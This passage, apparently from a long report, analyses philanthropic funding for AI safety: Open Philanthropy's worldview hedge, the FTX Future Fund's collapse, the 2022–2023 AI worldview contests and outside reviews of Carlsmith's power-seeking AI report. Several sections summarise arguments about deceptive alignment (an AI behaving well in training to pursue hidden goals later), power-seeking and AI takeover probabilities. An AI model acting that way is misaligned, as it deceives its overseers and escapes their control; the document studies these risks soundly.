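Half of $25 billion is $12.5 billion. Coefficient Giving would need eight or nine more years at its 2026 pace to put that much into AI and biosecurity, and its promises to GiveWell leave enough money to do so. The share of yearly spending going to these areas was below half in 2024 and 2025, but Open Philanthropy never said it should reach half every year. Neither those shares nor the 57% figure for 2026 can therefore show whether the expectation was met.

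The result for straightforward charity is more secure. Capital would have to exceed $55 billion for $5.5 billion to be less than a tenth of it. Karnofsky thought less than 1% would clearly be too little, and more than 50% would clearly be too much if other opportunities looked far better. A fifth of capital is well within those limits. The yearly result is less secure because it depends on the rule for dating commitments. If the whole $300 million is dated to October 2023, GiveWell's recommendations received no new commitment in 2024, and that year falls short of the 5% minimum.

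The 2019 amounts for policy and science appear too low to meet the commitments, since Open Philanthropy can't have given more than all effective altruist donors combined, but they may leave out relevant grants recorded under other causes. Karnofsky wanted grants to serve two purposes where possible, and he counted biosecurity research as a major contribution to the science programme. Policy work on AI or farm animals could similarly count towards the policy total. Determining whether each programme reached $50 million would require reading the individual grants for 2018 to 2022.

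### Did the hedge hold near-term spending up?

Based on Karnofsky's numbers, a longtermist funder using a single measure would have given GiveWell's charities little or nothing. Near-term and other causes received about 70% of the money in 2024 and 60% in 2025. Before crediting the hedge for this split, an analyst has to consider whether AI safety could have used more money.

For years, the AI safety field probably couldn't have used much more money. Coefficient Giving recalls that the field at first lacked talented people and a clear strategy. Its giving for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after staff concluded that better AI models had made experiments more useful and that money and talent had become the main limits. In 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* described tens of billions of dollars held up because very few people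 could find and check projects. Coefficient Giving also says staff time is its main constraint. Taking money from malaria nets would not have provided more grantmakers. GiveWell's recommendations let Coefficient Giving spend large sums with little work by its own staff.

But a shortage of good AI grants explains only why AI spending was low, not why Open Philanthropy spent on near-term causes. A funder that cared solely about the long-run future could have saved the money until good AI safety grants were available. Under the default approach, a grant has to do more good than the last dollar the funder ever expects to spend, so a year with few good AI grants is a reason to save rather than to buy bednets.

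The best evidence that the hedge affected spending comes from 2017. Open Philanthropy expected its giving to peak ten or more years later and could have saved the money. It calculated the $75 million for GiveWell's top charities from the two halves of the straightforward charity bucket, and said it had not based the amount on the charities' funding gaps or predictions about other donors. This links the hedge directly to a specific sum, which trends in yearly totals cannot do. The hedge may still have changed little, because Open Philanthropy already supported the same charities and also checked that the figure was not too far from the previous year's.

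The October 2023 allocation is a harder test because assets had fallen, leaving less money to divide among causes. GiveWell's recommendations still received $100 million a year, at most about 13% of Open Philanthropy's 2023 total. Open Philanthropy expected a small gap between GiveWell's bar and its own, possibly up to 30%, with a wide margin of error. If GiveWell's last grants were that much less cost-effective, allocating by cost-effectiveness alone would have favored a smaller amount, and part of the $100 million would be attributable to the hedge. However, the estimates are so uncertain that the gap may not exist.

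Fortunes have since grown so much that a funder using a single measure might now look diversified. Suppose such a funder had $21 billion, expected transformative AI within five years, and thought longtermist causes could use $2 billion a year until then. It would still have $11 billion when the technology arrived, too late to influence how that happened. Giving some of that money to malaria charities would sacrifice very little by its own measure. Large gifts to near-term causes in 2026 are therefore weaker evidence of hedging than the much smaller gifts of 2017.

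A few future transfers from AI to malaria will look like hedging but have another purpose. The Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it will receive any shares Coefficient Giving obtains by investing in AI safety and biosecurity companies. The aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work independent of those companies. The shares will produce no cash for some time.

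Funding for both AI and global health grew in 2026, so neither had to shrink for the other to grow. Berger wrote in March that some budget decisions between worldviews were still zero-sum, but he did not identify them. A clearer test would come if asset prices fell sharply while AI safety groups could still use several billion dollars a year. If the hedge held, GiveWell's recommendations would still receive at least 5% of each year's giving, even if Coefficient Giving believed some AI grants would do more good.

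## What the FTX collapse did to AI safety funding

Asset prices fell sharply in 2022, and in November AI safety also lost one of its largest funders, the Future Fund, within days. The fund stopped giving because FTX collapsed, not because its leaders had changed their minds about AI. Its closure is therefore a test of whether other funders step in when one disappears, which is the supposed benefit of having several.

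### From launch to bankruptcy

The Future Fund launched at the end of February 2022, with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. The fund gave applicants three weeks to respond to an open call, received more than 1,700 applications, and supported 69 of them. By April, more than 100 regrantors had their own budgets, ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and staff typically approved their choices within 72 hours.

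By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million:

| Area | Grants and investments | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million | 26% |
| Biological risks and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million | 23% |
| AI | 76 | $20 million | 15% |
| Everything else | 95 | About $48 million | 36% |

AI received the most grants but a modest share of the money. Regrantors chose 60 of the 76 AI grants, worth about $11 million, and the fund's own staff initiated only one, for $5 million.

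The total had reached $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022), and later that month the fund announced prizes for changing its views on AI. Its staff resigned in an open letter on 10 November (Fortune, 2022). In the letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Some grantees who had already received their money wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors, and others feared a clawback, a demand from the bankrupt company's estate to return it. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote that grantees had made decisions based on promises that "never materialized or were clawed back", but he gave no amounts.

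### How much money AI safety lost

McAleese put the Future Fund's AI safety grants at about $20 million from February to June 2022 and about $32 million from February to August. He left out grants made after 1 August because, he says, recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August, three months before the bankruptcy. The 11 August date probably reflects an American law that lets a bankrupt company's estate recover some payments made to creditors in the previous 90 days. But the estate can also recover gifts, and other transfers that brought the company nothing of similar value, from the previous two years, which covers every grant the fund made. Stopping at 1 August is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how much recipients kept, but they may have had to return some earlier grants too.

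The two figures may not count the same kinds of grants. The $20 million matches the total that the fund had labelled as AI by mid-June. Between then and 1 September, the fund's total for all causes rose by only $28 million. If $12 million of that went to AI, AI's share of new money would have jumped from 15% to 43% over the summer. More likely, McAleese found AI safety grants in the database that the fund had filed under other labels. The database also changed. A $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, was on the fund's website on 31 August but later disappeared.

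Neither figure separates money paid from money promised, and a grantee due to be paid in instalments may have received only the first. Fortune reported that one grantee outside AI, the news organisation ProPublica, told its staff that its work would continue "regardless of what happens with the remainder of the grant". The $32 million therefore overestimates what AI safety groups received and kept, but underestimates what they had been promised, because it omits everything from August to November.

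Even so, $32 million was a lot of money for the field at the time. The Future Fund awarded it in about five months, a pace of $77 million a year. Barnes counted $62.1 million of technical AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022, excluding evaluations and benchmarks. The LTFF recommended $13.0 million for all causes in the 16 months to April 2023. If two-thirds of that went to AI, as McAleese estimated for 2023, the LTFF was giving AI safety about $6.5 million a year, a fifth of what the Future Fund awarded in five months.

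Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees also led a $580 million funding round for the AI company Anthropic. Counting that investment as a grant would make FTX's contribution to AI safety look about 19 times as large, and make the loss look correspondingly larger.

The largest loss was expected future funding, which does not appear in any grant record. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks, a prediction that Berger called very wrong in hindsight. The collapse led Open Philanthropy to cut its estimate of future funding for that work by more than half. Organisations that had hired or made plans based on the same expectation also lost out, but an analyst can observe their loss only through what they and other funders did next.

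### Who replaced the money

A surviving funder that keeps its funding bar fixed should, in theory, replace all of the lost money. Open Philanthropy assumes by default that returns are logarithmic, so halving a field's funding doubles the good done by the next dollar. Many grants that used to fall short then clear the bar, and the funder keeps giving until the field's total funding returns to its old level. If the funder doubles its bar, it stops when the total reaches half the old level.

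Open Philanthropy raised its bar for funding and, in November 2022, paused most new commitments for AI, biosecurity and effective altruism, though it honoured existing commitments and still made some urgent grants. On 30 January 2023, Karnofsky announced in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that the pause had ended about a month earlier.

To set the new bar, Open Philanthropy staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, and some made by FTX-associated funders. They sorted the grants into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist spending in that period would have qualified outright, and about 70% would have qualified under some conditions, such as a grant taking little time to investigate. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a single estimate.

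He nevertheless expected longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, because the collapse had left many good projects without money. The two statements are compatible because about $55 of every $100 in earlier grants would pass again, which frees $45 for former FTX grantees and new applicants without increasing the budget. If Open Philanthropy followed this guidance, the collapse should have changed who received its money more than how much it gave.

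Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply, including people who had expected money from a Future Fund grantee. It held them to the same standard as other applicants, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It declined to insure grantees against clawbacks. In March 2024 Berger said that the programme had led to strong opportunities across the catastrophic-risk portfolio and that Open Philanthropy had helped some of the affected organisations, but he did not say how many or how much help they received.

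An outsider could estimate how many of the Future Fund's grantees Open Philanthropy funded after the collapse by looking for them in its 2023 records. This would work for organisations but miss many individuals, because the records omit most individuals' names. A researcher who lost a small FTX grant and got a new one from Open Philanthropy would look like someone who got no replacement funding. Many AI grants came through regrantors, and 110 of the 168 grants that regrantors had made by mid-June were under $50,000.

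The total did not rise to fill the gap in 2023. Berger wrote that grantmaking to confront catastrophic risks "hasn't increased much yet" and that the year's expansion was more about hiring. McAleese's figure of $46 million for 2023 and Barnes's count, in which technical grants peaked in 2022, are both incomplete, but neither suggests that Open Philanthropy replaced $32 million.

The LTFF had too little money to help. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on the fund's grants, says that the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available for longtermist projects. Under the new bar, it would have turned down 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. Applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund had $993,000 in reserve, about one month of spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the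 grants that cleared its bar.

After the collapse, the LTFF, like the rest of the field, depended on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. Open Philanthropy then offered to match small donors two to one, up to $3.5 million, while the fund tried to become more independent. McAleese reports that the LTFF granted $6.67 million in 2023, below its average pace of almost $10 million a year over the 16 months to April. One of its managers, Linchuan Zhang, said of a $200,000 grant from early 2022 that the same sum was arguably "much more costly now than a year ago".

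SFF is the only funder whose recorded growth is close to the size of the gap. McAleese puts its AI safety funding at about $30 million in 2023 and about $53 million since 2019. If the longer total runs to the end of 2023, SFF averaged less than $6 million a year before then. Its 2023 funding was about $24 million above that average, which is three-quarters of the Future Fund's $32 million. This probably overstates the change, since SFF may already have been well above its average in 2022. The figures also don't show whether Tallinn gave more because of the collapse or would have done so anyway.

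### The change by cause from 2022 to 2024

Rubens's data cover the years on both sides of the collapse. A reader of his first version calculated the change in each cause, in 2025 dollars. Since prices rose by about 7% between 2022 and 2024, the falls are smaller in the dollars that funders actually committed:

| Cause | Change, adjusted for inflation | Change in dollars of the day |
|---|---|---|
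| Global health | −9% | −2% |
| Longtermist | −13% | −7% |
| Animal welfare | −23% | −17% |
| Building effective altruism | −21% | −15% |
| Other | +23% | +32% |

Another reader pointed out that global health lost more dollars than longtermist work did, because it had much more funding to begin with. An analyst could therefore use the same spreadsheet to claim that the collapse hurt longtermist causes most, by measuring losses in percentages, or that it hurt global health most, by measuring them in dollars.

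The 13% fall in longtermist funding disappears under Rubens's own correction, which allowed for missing Open Philanthropy grants in 2024 but not in 2022. If the database was missing 13% of the longtermist money for 2024, that alone would account for the fall. The gap between McAleese's count and the official figure for that year suggests that even more was missing, although part of the gap comes from a difference in scope.

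The four grant databases that Rubens used don't include the Future Fund's, so the table apparently describes only the funders that survived. Adding the Future Fund would make the fall steeper. Suppose the surviving funders gave AI safety $100 million in 2022 and $87 million in 2024. Adding the Future Fund's $32 million to the 2022 total would make the drop 34% instead of 13%.

Surviving funders seem to have done the least to replace FTX money for building effective altruism, which was the Future Fund's largest area. Their recorded grants to it also fell. Rubens's quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants suggested that AI received more money than in the previous five years or so, and that funding for other catastrophic risks stayed about the same. Readers who knew the smaller organisations working on those other risks found that hard to believe, since several had shrunk.

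### The other shock of 2022

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by almost half during 2022, partly because Moskovitz still held a lot of stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company. By March 2024, the assets had regained about half of that loss. Any change in its grants after November 2022 could be due to this loss, FTX's collapse, or both.

The fall in assets and the loss of the Future Fund should affect causes differently. Berger explained that global health grants cluster near the funding bar, while grants to reduce catastrophic risks vary much more in estimated value. Suppose one programme has ten possible grants that all score between 10 and 12, and another has ten that score from 1 to 1,000. Raising the bar from 10 to 12 eliminates the whole first programme and perhaps one grant from the second. A fall in assets raises the bar, so it hits global health hardest. The loss of the Future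 Fund makes the remaining opportunities in catastrophic risk more valuable and doesn't affect global health, at least at first.

| Outcome at Open Philanthropy | If only its assets had fallen | If only FTX had collapsed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | Large cut | Little immediate change | Planned GiveWell allocation cut in 2022, and a lower one from 2023 |
| Catastrophic risks | Small cut | Increase | Little change in 2023 |
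| Longtermist share of giving | Up | Up | No clear rise before 2025 |

Both shocks should raise the longtermist share, so an analyst can't distinguish them from a higher share alone. The level of catastrophic-risk giving is more informative. It barely changed in 2023, which could mean either that the two effects roughly cancelled out or that neither had much effect.

Berger (2023) reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2022, but cut this to $350 million midway through the year because of the stock market. FTX still appeared solvent to outsiders at the time, so the whole $150 million cut was due to the fall in assets. The cut was nearly five times the AI safety money that McAleese attributes to the Future Fund.

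The cause of the next cut is harder to identify. The October 2023 commitment of $100 million a year was $250 million below the 2022 allocation. In April 2023, GiveWell expected roughly this amount, but a couple of years earlier it had expected more and was preparing to raise as much as $1 billion a year by 2025. The recorded fall in global health funding was far smaller, partly because GiveWell has other donors and partly because money from one year's allocation can reach charities the following year. For example, a $48.8 million grant for water treatment in Malawi came from the 2021 allocation.

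Open Philanthropy decided in the autumn of 2022 to review how it divided money between global health and longtermist work. Berger said in May 2023 that it did so because longtermist programmes could now absorb more money and the loss of assets had made the trade-offs more direct. He did not mention FTX as a reason. By March 2024, however, he was listing the collapse among the factors that strengthened the case for spending more on catastrophic risks, along with the fall in assets and the sudden public interest in AI. FTX thus seems to have influenced the review's conclusion more than the decision to hold it, though Berger did not say how much each factor mattered.

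Monthly grants don't offer a much cleaner separation, even though only the fall in assets could have affected July to October 2022. Open Philanthropy made about 142 longtermist grants in the 18 months that Karnofsky's staff reviewed, or about eight a month, so four months contain roughly 32. Even if grants arrived independently, the count in a later four-month period would have to differ by about 16, or half, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The pause also pushed some grants from the last weeks of 2022 into 2023, which would create a fall followed by a rise even if the annual budget had stayed the same.

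### The total, the split and the value of a second funder

The collapse almost certainly reduced total AI safety funding in late 2022, because the Future Fund stopped at once and Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments. It probably reduced the total in 2023 as well, though SFF may have covered much of the shortfall. There isn't enough evidence to tell whether it reduced the total in 2024, because the official figure of $168 million has no 2022 equivalent to compare it with and the public lists omit too much.

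The evidence that the collapse changed how Open Philanthropy divided its money between causes is stronger in documents than in grants. Berger's account is good evidence that the collapse made Open Philanthropy more willing to favour catastrophic risks. But longtermist work had received about 30% of all its spending through 2022, and AI and biosecurity received about 30% in 2024. The share reached about 40% only in 2025, three years after the collapse, when much else had changed. An increase in AI funding caused by the collapse would also be hard to detect. Even if Open Philanthropy had replaced the full $32 million in a single year, the increase would have been only slightly larger than the $26 million by which its AI total typically differed from Grilo's trend line.

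The Future Fund turned out to be a poor hedge against losing a funder. A second funder protects grantees when one fortune can shrink while the other holds up. But the Future Fund's money came from cryptocurrency and Good Ventures' came largely from technology stocks, and in 2022 the first was wiped out and the second fell by half. The Future Fund may even have weakened Open Philanthropy's own commitment, since a funder that expects tens of billions of dollars from someone else has less reason to build up its own programme.

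Shared exposure to technology wealth is only part of the explanation. In January 2023, with assets still depressed, Karnofsky estimated that longtermist spending would have to roughly double to be on course to use up the available capital in about 20 years, assuming that longtermist work would get only 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's money. At a 5% real return, spending 8% of the starting capital each year uses it up in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% makes it last about 50. Open Philanthropy could therefore have afforded to replace the Future Fund's AI grants for several years. It chose a higher bar for grants and a slower expansion, partly to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" that Berger saw in some of the FTX-era grants, and it needed more staff before it could give much more.

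## Whether contests and outside reviews changed grants

The Future Fund's staff resigned in November 2022, seven weeks into a contest that might have shown publicly whether a funder had changed its views on AI. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023 and also asked outsiders to review its research on AI risk. If the contest or the reviews changed Open Philanthropy's grants, the effect should appear in its grant record, or at least in the reasons it gave for its decisions.

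### The Future Fund's unfinished contest

The Future Fund tied its prizes to specific probabilities. Beckstead and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at 15%, the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%, and the chance of AGI by 2100 at 60%. Analysis that moved the 2043 figure to 10% or 45%, or the 2100 figure to 30%, would win $500,000. Analysis that moved either the chance of catastrophe or the 2043 figure below 3% or above 75% would win the top prize of $1.5 million. On the curve that cuts the AI budget by two-thirds when the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to 7%, a fall to 3% cuts the budget by about 90%, and a rise to 75% multiplies it by ten.

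Because of these thresholds, a $1.5 million award would have shown outsiders that the fund had changed its view by at least a known amount. An analyst could then have looked for a matching change in its grants. If no entry crossed a threshold, the fund still planned to make at least six smaller awards worth at least $195,000 in total, so outsiders could also have seen that no entry had persuaded it. But the fund kept the final say and did not intend to explain why it had refused a prize.

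The organisers acknowledged that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI to admit a mistake. They planned to have the forecasting company Good Judgment select a second panel, made up of superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events). If this panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, the entrant could still receive at least $200,000. But the panel could not make the fund adopt a new probability, and it had no say over grants.

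The contest was due to close on 23 December. After the resignations, Beckstead added a note saying the prizes would very probably never be paid and encouraging entrants to submit their work to Open Philanthropy instead. The fund was no longer making grants, so nobody could find out whether a change in its beliefs would have changed its grants.

### Open Philanthropy's contest and its winners

Open Philanthropy's contest accepted any essay first published since the day the Future Fund's contest had opened (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Entrants could address either the chance that AGI would arrive by 2043 or the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if it arrived by 2070. The judges, all Open Philanthropy employees, began with estimates for 2043 that ranged from about 10% to about 45%. The Future Fund had set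 the same figures as thresholds for a $500,000 prize, so the gap between the most and least sceptical judges was already larger than the shift in the Future Fund's estimate that an essay would have needed to cause to win.

Open Philanthropy's essay contest drew 135 entries. Six winners shared $225,000, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Open Philanthropy based two-thirds of the judging on how far an essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on how far it clarified the underlying concepts. It promised six prizes whatever the judges concluded, so an essay could win $50,000 because the judges preferred it to other entries, even if it barely changed their beliefs.

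One first prize went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for *AGI and the EMH*, which uses interest rates to infer what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so either expectation should raise interest rates. A standard model gives the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate as *r* = *ρ* + *σg*, where *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance of dying, *σ* is how much they want to keep their consumption steady, and *g* is economic growth. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30% a year, which transformative AI might bring, implies 31%. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

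Either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, in which case AI safety is less urgent, or markets are badly wrong. If markets are wrong, philanthropists can borrow cheaply and spend more on AI safety now. The essay therefore supports either less or more spending on AI safety, depending on how much the reader trusts markets. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* disputes the evidence, arguing that an investor who expects AGI soon has little to gain from betting on it, because by the time the bet pays off the investor will be either dead or too rich for the money to matter. Such an investor would spend more instead, but no individual can spend enough to move interest rates much.

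In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton questioned whether deceptive alignment, a step in many accounts of AI catastrophe, is likely. In deceptive alignment, an AI system with goals of its own behaves well during training so that it can pursue them later. To do this, it must have goals about the outside world, care about the distant future, understand what its trainers want, and know that it is in training. Wheaton argued that a system that has read huge amounts of text will understand what its trainers want well before it develops long-term goals. Further training would then steer it towards the intended goal before it has any motive to deceive. He wrote that his conclusion warranted a review of priorities within alignment research and between causes.

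*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which Bates wrote for the Future Fund's contest, estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. Persuading the fund of that figure would have earned the $1.5 million prize. Bates mainly argued that a single average misleads when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. But a low typical value doesn't always justify a low budget. If there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 70%, the average is about 15%. A funder who maximises expected value would keep spending, and would pay a great deal to learn which case is true.

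*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses past events similar to the arrival of superhuman AI to estimate a starting probability that AGI takes control of the resources humans now hold. The estimates range from 5% to 60%, with an average of roughly 16% to 26%. These figures aren't obviously lower than what the judges already believed.

The other first prize went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities that leaves safety methods behind. Michael Cohen won a third prize for arguing that AI systems trained to imitate people are probably safe.

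Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its view of AI. *The Extinction Tournament* compares these forecasts with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 16% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes. His figure is 16 times the superforecasters' estimate (about 1%) and 2.5 times the experts' (about 6%). Participants still rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

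Few of the winners said what a funder should do with its money, so most of the directions in this table are inferences from their arguments:

| Winner | Total AI safety spending | Kinds of work |
|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | Less if markets are right, more if they are wrong | No clear change |
| Pope | Less | Less preparation for a sudden jump in abilities |
| Wheaton | Less | Less on deceptive alignment, more on governance and other dangers |
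| Freitas-Groff | Unclear | No clear change |
| Cohen | Less | More on encouraging developers to use imitation |
| Bates | Less, if the funder accepts 1.6% | More on finding out whether the risk is high or low |
| FRI | Less | More forecasting research |

### How far the judges moved

Five of the seven works point towards lower AI spending, but the judges may have valued a work for something other than its conclusion. Schukraft wrote that most winning entries made several claims, some of which the judges found much more compelling than others. The judges liked some essays because they argued clearly for conclusions the judges rejected. The announcement did not identify which essays these remarks described or give the judges' estimates after reading the essays.

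Schukraft said the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", but he warned against treating Open Philanthropy as having a single view. He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy, because the contest sought the best challenges to its worldview. His explanation is incomplete, because essays could also have challenged that worldview by arguing that the risk was higher. The judges' estimates of the chance of catastrophe went no higher than about 50%, so an essay arguing for 90% would have challenged all of them.

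Before entries closed, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to the choice of judges. He wrote that a foundation offering a scientific prize would ordinarily put at most one or two of its own people on the panel and fill the rest with leading researchers in the field. He expected a panel drawn from a like-minded group to confirm what the group already thought. Schukraft replied that he shared the worry about groupthink and that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges. It decided against them because the aim was to update its own thinking, which outsiders would find harder to represent.

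Both sides have a point. Outside judges would have been better able to recognise a good argument that Open Philanthropy's staff were inclined to dismiss. In-house judges were closer to the grant decisions, so a change in their views was more likely to affect grants. Another commenter suggested that the funder could commit to acting on the judgment of a diverse outside group. That commitment would be easy to test, because the group's verdict would be public before the grants were.

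### The before-and-after test

If the judges accepted the winners' main conclusions, AI spending should have been lower than it would otherwise have been. The reduction should have started in June 2023 at the earliest and reached its full size by about the end of 2026.

The likely size of the contest's effect depends on how much the judges changed their estimates, which Open Philanthropy did not publish. If their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 20% to 18%, and they had full control of the budget, AI spending would fall by about 14% on the same curve as before. The official 2024 total of $168 million would then have been about $195 million without the contest. That $27 million difference is close to the amount by which Open Philanthropy's AI total used to vary from its trend in a typical year.

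Spending rose, although the contest was predicted to reduce it. McAleese's count of the funder's AI grants increased by 38% between 2023 and 2024, and the official series then doubled in 2025 and is on course to nearly triple in 2026. These increases rule out a very large cut due to the contest, but a cut of 14% remains possible. A two-thirds cut in 2025 would mean that the contest prevented about $700 million of grants in a field that was short of people to assess them.

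Biosecurity offers a comparison because essays about AI gave Open Philanthropy little reason to change its biosecurity grants. Open Philanthropy's figures imply about $30 million for biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million in 2026. Biosecurity funding grew about as fast as AI funding in 2025 and probably more slowly in 2026. If the essays were gradually holding AI funding back as grants came up for renewal, it should have grown more slowly than biosecurity funding. This comparison can't detect an effect that was complete by 2024, and forecasts that transformative AI would arrive sooner may have hidden a later effect.

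The makeup of the grants is harder to interpret. Funding for technical research other than evaluations and benchmarks fell by about 60% between 2022 and 2024. Wheaton and Pope had both criticized reasons for doing some of that research, which could have contributed to the fall, but Open Philanthropy also paused new commitments and raised its funding bar during those years, before the contest. Technical funding then more than tripled in 2025. A funder persuaded that deceptive alignment was very unlikely would have had less reason to expand so quickly.

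In December 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $6.3 million over three years to FRI, one of the prizewinners. The grants were worth 84 times FRI's prize, but the prize could not have prompted them because it came nine months later. They could be a response to the tournament, which had ended in October, but Schukraft describes them only as support for FRI's future research. Paying an organisation that challenges the funder's views is also part of the cost of hedging, and it is evidence that the hedge worked only if the results change what the funder supports elsewhere.

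### Outside reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy had already exposed its view of AI risk to critics in 2021. Joe Carlsmith, who worked there, had drafted a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the question into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build sufficiently capable AI systems (65%).
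- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
- The problem grows until humanity has lost control (40%).
- That loss of control is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) publishes outside reviews and summarizes each reviewer's estimates and objections. It now includes twelve reviews, two of which Carlsmith added later. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same format.

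| Reviewer | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 | A main reason for differing from Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Over 77% | Expects AI sooner and a poor response to warnings |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Expects AI around 2030, perhaps without useful warnings |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Thinks the report underrates the danger of having many developers |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Wants more attention to the balance between safe and unsafe AI systems |
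| Neel Nanda | 9% | Thinks the report neglects biases in decisions to use AI |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | Is more hopeful about avoiding large failures |
| David Wallace | 2% | Expects AI later and doubts that training will set goals so crudely |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Expects early failures to prompt corrections |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Expects AI later and thinks correction is fairly easy |
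| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Thinks it may be easy to select AI systems that don't seek power |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Under 0.001% | Expects human misuse to provide warnings |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Doubts that AI systems would tend to seek power |

The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest, and whether the reviews should have raised or lowered a funder's spending depends on how the funder combines them. The median is 2.75%, and the average is about 17%, most of which comes from Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates. On the curve used above, a funder with a budget based on Carlsmith's 5% would cut it by more than half if it adopted the median and raise it more than fivefold if it adopted the average. An analyst who wanted to find that the reviews had changed grants could therefore credit them with almost any large change in spending.

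Estimates by one of the Future Fund's own staff conflicted sharply with its published estimate. Aschenbrenner, who helped write the contest announcement, had given a 25% chance that the relevant AI systems would be possible by 2070. Dividing his 0.5% risk estimate by that figure gives a risk of about 2% if such systems arrive, which is below the 3% threshold for the $1.5 million prize. He may have changed his mind by September 2022, and the announcement described its probabilities as Beckstead's own. Still, the disagreement shows that a published probability may reveal little about what a whole organisation believes.

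A later group of reviewers gave Open Philanthropy another reason to reconsider. The Future Fund had commissioned Good Judgment to have superforecasters assess Carlsmith's report, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. The 21 superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform with some additional forecasters, and gave final answers in May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith reported that they put the overall risk at 1%. They gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three steps of his argument, including a 58% chance that safe systems would be difficult to build. But they saw only a 25% chance that unsafe systems would do enormous damage, and a 5% chance that such damage would lead to humanity losing control.

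Their answers also depend on how the question is asked. Multiplying their median for each step gives about 0.2% instead of 1%, which would change the budget roughly tenfold on the same curve. When asked about AGI more generally, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. That is below the Future Fund's 7% threshold, although the fund's question had no such end date.

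Carlsmith wrote that he had become somewhat more sceptical of his own view but had not moved heavily towards the forecasters' view. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, doubted how far to trust forecasters on such distant questions, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried. He also considered the last step largely a question of ethics. A participant in FRI's tournament replied that most of its superforecasters had not engaged with the arguments in any depth, which gives Carlsmith another reason not to defer to them.

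*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* reports on a project that brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not, and it suggests that further debate may not settle much. The worried group most wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power. Evidence that would persuade one group would often not persuade the other. A thorough and sincere review can therefore leave a funder's estimate and budget almost unchanged.

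Neither of Carlsmith's posts about the reviews connects them to a grant. This is only weak evidence that the reviews had no effect, because the reasons for a grant would normally appear in its write-up. An analyst could search saved copies of Open Philanthropy's grant pages from December 2021 onwards for Carlsmith's report, the reviewers' names and Good Judgment. Beyond describing the risk, a mention would have to cite a reviewer's argument as a reason for changing the size of the grant or the decision to make it.

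### A review that did reach the budget

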